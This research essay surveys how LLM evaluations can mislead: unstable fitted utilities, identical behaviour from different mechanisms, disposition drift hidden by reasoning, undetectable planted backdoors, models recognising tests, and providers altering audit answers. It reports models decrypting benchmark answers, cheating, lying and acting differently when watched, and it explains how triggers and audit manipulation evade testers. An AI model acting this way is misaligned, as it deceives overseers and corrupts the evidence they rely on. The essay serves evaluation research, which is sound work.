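Mazeika and colleagues argue, partly from white-box evidence, that the values are internal. In larger models, a simple formula applied to the internal activity predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. When they also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

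The best-known results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives there, then looked for numbers of lives in different countries that had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Such rates are very sensitive to differences in utility. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), so a gap of 2.3*a* between the curves gives a rate of ten to one, while a gap of 1.6*a* gives five to one.

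### How stable are the fitted preferences?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some of the 11 countries over others, as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

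Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models and varied whether the scale ran up or down and whether the model answered with a number or in words. These format changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries. In a separate test, the models compared job application letters written to express different cultural values. Asking them for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

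The neutral answers do not refute the exchange rates. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, a difference they point out. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. A model may have learned to call all lives equal and still lean consistently one way when it has to choose. The forced choices are evidence of this leaning, but they don't show that it would affect a decision in which the model could treat both people equally.

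Mazeika and colleagues had already considered whether forced choices hide indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. They concluded that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. The averaging is sensible, but the data don't establish that the fixed letter expresses indifference. A slight bias towards the letter A would also decide close choices without changing clear ones, and averaging would improve the fit in that case too.

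Models differ in how often they take a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked for their preferences directly, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forced choice therefore produces complete rankings even for models that would usually decline to rank the options.

The wording of a question affects a model's choices less than the task the model is doing when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues tried seven languages, spelling mistakes, different labels and unrelated computer code before the question, and GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices that five models made while writing texts such as news articles, Reddit posts and video scripts.

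Five models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy, while doing different writing tasks. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between pairs of tasks. The differences were significant in 111 of 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B the least. All five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script than on average across tasks.

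In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same when the task changed. But exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one region worth one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. It is therefore much safer to claim that a model ranks one broad kind of outcome above another than that it trades lives at ten to one.

Choice frequencies can reflect both preferences and mistakes. If a model chooses *x* over *y* 70% of the time, it may have a weak preference for *x*. Or it may always prefer *x* but answer at random 60% of the time, choosing *x* in half of those cases. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a choice rule that includes such random lapses. It combines results from 15 kinds of choice task to estimate several preferences at once, including concern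 for others and for the environment. No single task could identify all of these preferences.

If fitted utilities were goals, we might expect a model to work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third.

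Other language models, which did not see the prompts, preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models that wrote the texts could write better, since adding an appeal to make a strong effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also sometimes affected the writing. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause.

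A ranking can therefore predict forced choices very well and still fail to predict effort. It may predict other behaviour better, since Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals. Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment covered only writing tasks, so it does not show whether fitted utilities would predict what an agent does when it can bring about one of the outcomes itself.

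## When do the same answers come from different internal processes?

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by sending it symbols and recording its outputs. His paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* deals with machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output.

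Suppose one such machine has two states and reports whether it has received an odd number of 1s. Another has four states and counts the 1s in a repeating cycle from 0 to 3, but it also reports only whether the count is odd. Only the four-state machine stores whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four. The two machines give the same output after every sequence of inputs, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can show which one is being tested. At best, the experimenter can identify the smallest machine that behaves the same way.

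Moore also proved that a finite experiment on an unknown machine cannot achieve even that. Whatever inputs the experimenter has tried, other machines would have given the same outputs so far but will give different ones later. Ruling them out requires other knowledge, such as a limit on the number of states.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Programmers write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, and the machine stores them. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because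 the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block's rough count comes to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a counterexample only has to be possible to refute a definition. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument for a different reason, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

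The size of the table matters more for testing than it did for Block. A table of all conversations is impossible to build, but a table for a known test is easy. If the hospital library always used the same 200 questions, 200 stored answers would be enough for a perfect score.

### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

Moore and Block show that a system's answers don't always settle how it produced them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows which claims about mechanism an experiment can establish and how many trials that takes.

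A tester wants to establish a claim such as "at most three components carry this computation" and has a list of possible trials. In each trial, the tester sets some part of the system, runs the system and records a result. A certificate is a rule for when to stop and declare the claim true. If the claim is false, the chance that a tester following the rule ever declares it true must be at most α, for example 5%.

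The difficulty comes from other mechanisms that would make the claim false but produce similar results. Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ one of these alternatives. For a trial of type *a*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)) is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of θ when θ is true. In other words, it measures how much evidence one trial gives on average. If the tester spends a share *w*ₐ of the trials on type *a*, the information distance is

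*D*∗ = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)).

The minimum finds the alternative that is hardest to tell from the truth, and the maximum finds the mix of trials that separates the two best. Each trial then adds *D*∗ to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio on average. To keep the error rate at α, the ratio has to reach about 1/α. He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to declare the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

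log(1/α) / *D*∗

trials. For α = 5%, this is 3.0/*D*∗.

The formula also covers claims about behaviour. Suppose an assistant never invents references, and the tester wants to show that it does so in fewer than 0.1% of answers. The closest alternative is an assistant that invents references in exactly 0.1% of answers. The probability of an answer with no invented references is 1 for the actual assistant and 0.999 for the alternative, so *D*∗ is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. The tester therefore needs at least about 2,995 trials, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three.

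If *D*∗ is zero, some mechanism that makes the claim false matches the true mechanism's results in every available trial, exactly or as closely as we like. The tester may certify the claim at most 5% of the time under the false mechanism. Since the results look the same under both, the tester can't certify it more than 5% of the time under the true mechanism either. More trials of the same kind would not change this. The tester needs a new kind of trial, because *D*∗ depends on what the tester can set and record.

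### Two small networks with identical answers

He and colleagues built a pair of networks for which *D*∗ is exactly zero if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. One is a recurrent network, whose four units feed back into each other. Each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. The units make random errors and are right between 78% and 85% of the time. The tester sets unit 1 and reads it two steps later. The initial settings of the other three units cancel out because each affects the result twice, so the reading depends only on the initial setting of unit 1 and the random errors.

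The other network is a chain with no feedback. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is right 69.7% of the time. The tester sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two steps later. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303² = 57.8%. The recurrent network's error rates also give 57.8%, so the two networks' answers have the same distribution.

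Integrated information, which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness, depends on the wiring. It measures, roughly, how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would disappear if someone cut the system into parts in the least damaging way. The value is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No number of input-output tests could show that the recurrent network's value is above zero.

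Recording one interior unit halfway through gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. So few trials are enough partly because the tester already knows the system is one of two fully specified networks. A tester who had to rule out every other possible wiring would need more trials.

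Internal recordings don't always help either. If the tester records only three units of a four-unit network, networks with anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information can produce the same one-step data. More one-step recordings of those three units don't reduce this uncertainty, but recording at a later step or setting the fourth unit directly can resolve it.

### One attention head or five

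These networks are artificial, but ordinary training also produces models that do the same task through different internal processes. A study by He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model released for research. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the training data.

The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. He and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this answer. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones, and this model has 144 of them. The experiment had three steps:

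1. Run the model on a second prompt in which the other name is repeated, so that the right answer is John.
2. Run the original prompt, but replace the outputs of a few chosen heads at the last word with their outputs from the second prompt.
3. Count a success if the model now prefers John to Mary.

A set of heads counted as sufficient if this worked on more than 90% of prompts. All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate on the task. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. That run was 97% accurate, and one of the single-head runs was 99% accurate.

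The 90% cut-off can exaggerate small differences, because it counts a head that succeeds on 91% of prompts as sufficient alone but not one that succeeds on 89%. The largest differences between runs were much bigger, with the best single head carrying the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

The heads involved can also change during training while accuracy stays about the same. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set that the search found varied between one and five heads, and its size changed 12 times between consecutive checkpoints.

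Larger models can also reach the same answers through different internal processes. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two attention heads to do this, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed exactly three.

The information distance explains why some of these claims take many more interventions to certify than others. Showing that a set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts takes at least 180 interventions on average if its true rate is 95%, and at least about 5,200 if its true rate is 91%. In simulated audits of the Pythia runs, the median number of interventions was 2.3 times the minimum. Estimating success rates from 100 prompts was unreliable near the cut-off. When a smaller set's true rate was below the cut-off by two percentage points or less, the estimate still led to the conclusion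 38% of the time that the set was sufficient.

The ten runs are weaker evidence that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour than the pair of small networks is, because accuracy is only one summary of a model's answers. Models with different weights almost certainly give different probabilities to many words, so a more detailed behavioural test could probably tell the ten runs apart. That test would still not show how many heads carry the answer, unless the tester already knew how that number affects the outputs.

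### A change that appeared only without reasoning

A model can also give the same answers after its weights have changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines disposition drift as a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Unlike the general tests for a changed model, Kaplan's method measures particular tendencies and shows how large a change it could have missed.

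The basic unit is a stem, a single question about one tendency. Kaplan wrote 30 stems about self-interest, which asked whether the tested model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. A language model wrote six paraphrases of each, making 180 probes. Another 30 stems asked whether the tested model accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests came from an existing benchmark. The model that wrote the paraphrases also graded the answers. Each stem's paraphrases form a cluster, so Kaplan computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole stems.

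A null test showed how much the measurements vary when nothing has changed. Every version of the model answered every probe twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, as many as we would expect by chance. Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B, this was about three percentage points when the model reasoned before answering and 6.5 or more when it did not.

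To produce drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan also used published software to find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. Kaplan then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model along that direction. The table gives this shift as a percentage of the shift caused by purely harmful training, next to the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest.

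| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. On new medical questions, the same model gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, became less aligned, much as Qwen did with reasoning off.

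Even very brief reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% level, the drift was 21 points without reasoning and five points with reasoning limited to 256 tokens, although the limit usually cut the reasoning off. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, but that difference is less certain.

Kaplan found misaligned written reasoning followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, though the grader had been checked only on answers, not on reasoning. Reasoning may have made answers more aligned because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly, or because reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. With reasoning, the model trained on correct advice also gave close to 100% aligned answers, which leaves little room for differences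 to show, but Kaplan calculates that this can explain only part of a 30-point gap.

Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything, so they are evidence of what training had changed in the weights but don't show that a harmful tendency was active while the model reasoned. The readings also react to harmless changes. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading without making the answers less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Without that comparison, a tester could easily have mistaken ordinary fine-tuning for a dangerous change.

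In this case, an outsider could have found the drift without internal access by switching reasoning off. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning on and off, since companies often shorten or disable it to save time and money. Some services don't let outsiders turn reasoning off, so tests of those services are evidence only about how the model behaves with reasoning on.

### The same response to a risky and a harmless request

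Kaplan compared different versions of a model on the same questions. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, instead gave one model, Minerva-7B-Instruct, pairs of questions that should get different responses. The model was trained mainly on Italian and English text. Each of the 124 pairs had a prompt that carried some professional risk, such as disclosing confidential information, and a control that differed only in the few words that made the first prompt risky.

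The model complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and refused both out of caution in another 20. In these 79 pairs (64% of the total), the model's decision to comply or refuse was no evidence that it distinguished the risky request from the harmless one. It refused only the risky prompt in 22 pairs. In the remaining 23 it refused both, but it refused the harmless prompt because it lacked information, so Davide and Collovà set those pairs aside as badly designed.

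Davide and Collovà then looked for a difference inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activity in the model's middle layers into scores for words it could be about to say. For each prompt, they subtracted the highest score among words of caution from the highest score among words of compliance. If the result was lower for the risky prompt than for its control, the model was leaning more towards caution internally.

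After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant in two of the 12 categories, confidentiality and pressure to agree with the user. Most of the other categories had only ten pairs, too few to rule out a difference. Davide and Collovà did not test whether the internal difference was present in the pairs that got matching responses. They also did not change the internal activity to see whether it affected the decision to refuse. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the model represents risks it doesn't act on, but only for two kinds of risk.

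The comparison also depends on how they scored the behaviour. They looked for phrases that mark a refusal, so two answers counted as the same if the model complied in both, even if only one included a warning. Comparing the full text of several answers to each prompt might have revealed differences in many of the 79 pairs.

A second experiment, by Davide and Collovà, included an intervention as well as tests that used only inputs and outputs. These tests presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. When a question assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong about only one to four facts, depending on the wording. These results show that the model can often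 give the correct fact when asked directly, even if it accepts the false version when a question assumes it.

The model gave 29 false answers across the five wordings. In 25 of them, the correct name was among the ten highest-scoring words in the middle layers. Davide and Collovà then removed the direction in the internal activity that corresponded to the false name and had the model answer again. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. In those 11 cases, the internal signal for the false name had helped prevent the correct answer.

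Being able to read a fact from a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it. Davide and Collovà also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell true premises from false ones. The best classifier was right 77% of the time, but removing the direction such a classifier relied on corrected none of the 25 answers.

### Does the mechanism matter if the behaviour is the same?

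Someone who only wants to use a model may not care how it produces its answers. Block quotes a similar view from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human, however different its internal mechanisms were. On Block's reading, Dummett thinks internal processes matter only as far as they affect what a system does or would do.

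For most practical purposes, internal differences don't matter when two systems behave identically on every input and under every setting that anyone might use. A customer doesn't need to know whether a parity counter has two states or four. Block would answer that the way a system works can still determine whether it is intelligent, and He and colleagues treat consciousness in a similar way. But Block does not claim that every internal difference matters. In his view, Martians who behaved as we do but processed information very differently could be just as intelligent.

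However, a tester sees only some inputs under some settings, and two systems that agree on those may differ on others. Kaplan's two models gave equally aligned answers about self-interest when reasoning was on, but not when it was off. Even the two networks in He and colleagues' work behave identically only at one delay between input and output.

Cherep and colleagues describe an example from simulated robots. A simple controller that moved the legs in a fixed rhythm, without using sensors, did about as well on standard walking tests as controllers trained by trial and error. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse but the simple one kept working. The original scores gave no indication of this, but anyone who knew which controllers relied on sensors could have predicted it.

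Knowing how a program works is useful because it helps predict what the program will do in untested cases. Suppose one program adds numbers and another looks up the answers in a table covering every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. They agree on all 10,000 pairs. Someone who has read both programs knows that only the first can add 100 and 100, while a tester with black-box access has to try that input to find out.

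## Can a model pass a large test and behave differently elsewhere?

A language model can pass a large test and fail later, even if the tester sampled the test inputs well and graded every answer correctly. The failure may depend on a trigger that none of those inputs contained. The model may recognise tests and respond to them differently. Or the company that runs the model may alter the answers when it knows an auditor is asking.

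### Triggers that random probes miss

A trigger is a feature of the input without which a hidden behaviour does not appear. Suppose the library's assistant invents references only when a question contains one particular phrase of ten tokens, and that its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible ten-token phrases is

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰.

A tester who sends random ten-token phrases has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of hitting the trigger with each probe. Sending a billion probes a second for a century would total about 3 × 10¹⁸, and the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about 3 in 10³². Longer probes hardly help, since a random probe of 1,000 tokens contains 991 ten-token phrases and so improves the odds by a factor of only about 1,000.

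When a tester samples real questions rather than random strings, the chance of including a trigger depends on how often it occurs in those questions. If the trigger is any mention of a certain disease, and one question in 10,000 mentions it, then 30,000 random questions have a 95% chance of including at least one mention. But if the trigger is a phrase that nobody types by accident, a sample of traffic won't contain it, however large the sample is.

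In that case the estimated behaviour rate is still accurate, because the rate in ordinary traffic stays close to zero until someone who knows the phrase starts using it. The library can conclude that its staff will rarely see an invented reference, but not that nobody can make the assistant invent one.

If a partly correct phrase had a partial effect, a tester could find the whole phrase one token at a time. This would take at most 10 × 100,000 = 1 million probes, far fewer than random guessing would need. A tester gets no such clue when the behaviour appears only with the complete phrase, and there may be no other clue.

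### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some triggers cannot be found by any efficient search. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's own test data, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

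The definition compares a normal training procedure, which produces a clean classifier *h*, with one that inserts a backdoor and produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input *x* so that *h*′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who sends inputs and reads outputs can tell *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The tester may choose each input based on earlier answers, so the definition covers adaptive searches as well as random samples.

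By the theorem, a dishonest trainer can do this to any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. An efficient tester who found an input on which the two classifiers differ could also forge such signatures, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. This holds even if the tester can also query the clean classifier, so a two-sample test against a trusted copy would find no difference, and the two classifiers have practically the same accuracy.

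The theorem covers classifiers, not language models, and applies only to triggers that somebody planted and holds the key to. It does not cover triggers that arise by accident in training, which may be easy or hard to find. It proves that undetectable triggers are possible, but does not show how many planted triggers are undetectable or whether any company has planted one. A tester with unlimited computing power could still detect such a trigger.

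Goldwasser and colleagues proved that planted triggers can be undetectable even to testers who can read the weights, but only for two special training methods. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to neural networks in general, provided that developers routinely obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation makes a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program does. The paper also extends the idea to language models, assuming access to a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The constructions are good evidence against any general guarantee that testing will find planted triggers, but they don't indicate whether a particular commercial model has one.

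Some defences don't require finding the trigger. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure, including the random choices, but this helps little if the customer also relies on the trainer to design the procedure. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but Goldwasser and colleagues show this only for a user who knows how far a triggered input can differ from the original. A few rounds of further training by the customer may not help, because some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct survive it.

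Less sophisticated triggers have been a practical problem too. Audits in 2026 missed narrow planted behaviours unless the auditors knew where to look.

### How easily models recognise tests

A trigger can also be something that all the probes have in common. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, it may behave differently in each, and more probes of the same kind won't reveal this.

In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published measurements of how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work, in fresh sessions, and asked whether each came from real traffic or an evaluation. For every group of ordinary tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were both public and private, and covered coding, mathematics and misconduct. Its reasoning mostly referred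 to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it had raised the possibility unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, it explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. It reasoned about how someone might oversee or grade its work in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. In simulated deployments, which replay real conversations using a new model, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic on all three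 of the study's measures.

Suppose the library's assistant invents a source in 0.1% of its answers when it takes a question for a test, and in 2% when it does not. If it recognises 99% of the questions in an ordinary test and mistakes 5.4% of real questions for tests, the test would measure a rate of 0.12%, while staff would see 1.9%, 16 times as high. Using more probes would make the test's estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate. A simulated deployment in which the assistant suspected a test 14% of the time, or 2.6 times as often as in real use, would measure 1.7%, which is close enough to the real rate to be useful.

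This calculation assumes that the assistant notices tests while answering as often as it can identify them when asked. Nobody has a good way to check that. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only those remarks would conclude that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

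Researchers with white-box access have instead looked in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real WildChat messages. At its best layer, the signal would correctly rank a test prompt above a WildChat message more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of recognition, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers did. The signal may partly reflect differences in format between tests and chats. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

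*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared internal signals of evaluation awareness with answers to direct questions in 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The internal signal was generally stronger. For example, the largest Gemma 2 model classified only 50.7% of situations correctly when asked, no better than guessing and worse than the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

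To get a label for every prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's exam questions, 14.8% of answers to WildChat messages and 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding a statement to the instructions that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. This model seems to recognise exams easily and harmful requests hardly at all, unlike OpenAI's detector, which was given whole transcripts and a direct question. No existing technique for reading the model's internal activity could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

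### Does recognising a test change the behaviour?

A model may recognise every test without changing its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The size and direction of the effect vary from study to study.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its stored answers. Those runs inflate the model's score as a measure of web research.

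For other behaviours, the easiest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. *HarvestBench* (2026) is a game that measures whether an AI agent will give something up to avoid killing animals. Telling the models that this was an evaluation reduced Claude Sonnet's rate of killing animals from 19% to 10%, but did not significantly change Claude Haiku's. Adding that the treatment of animals counted towards the score reduced both rates to below 1%. The models often spontaneously described the task as a game or simulation, but this did not predict how they treated the animals.

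In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a similar pattern in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling the agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, which reversed direction when the description was wrong. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. A recognisable test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

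In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's compliance also varied with the kind of test its reasoning described. The compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the reasoning treated a request as a test of instruction following than when it treated the request as a test of the model's boundaries. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models about the evaluation made them distort information less and take fewer risky actions, but also made them underperform slightly more. The increase in underperformance would be a problem for anyone testing what a model can do at its best.

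A null result in these experiments doesn't show that recognition has no effect, because a model that already recognises nearly every test learns nothing new from a notice that it is being tested. Making the model less suspicious is more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. Researchers damped internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more, as it would if recognition had been restraining it, but the damping may also have made it less wary in general. Experiments on written reasoning also disagree. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about testing in that reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects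 on open models' answers.

The newest evidence is tentative but suggests a stronger reaction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested one line in one environment, and peralice chose that line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work.

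Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate of any model tested on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing. It averaged about 10% over the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, it did cheat on a public coding task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, a low rate of cheating on obvious traps is poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

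A developer could estimate how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test, and report the estimate with the test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using readings of the model's internals, Anthropic judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A reader can't use the 43% to correct the test results, as they could use a grader's known error rates, because the choices might have been better or worse if the model hadn't treated the situation as a test.

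### When the provider changes the answers

Even a model that treats tests like any other input can get a misleading result if its provider knows which questions come from an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from advertising. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used when searching its ad library for scams, then had run the same searches and deleted the ads it found.

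In work published in August 2026, Godinot and colleagues calculated how little a provider has to change. Suppose a regulator checks whether a model approves people from two groups equally often, and tolerates a gap of up to ε. The audit has 400 questions, 200 about each group. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. A provider whose gap is one point above the tolerance can therefore pass by changing two answers. In general, it has to change at least

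(|*d*| − ε) × *n*(min)

answers, rounded up, where *d* is the true gap on the audit questions and *n*(min) is the number of questions about the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 questions were about the smaller group, a single changed answer could be enough.

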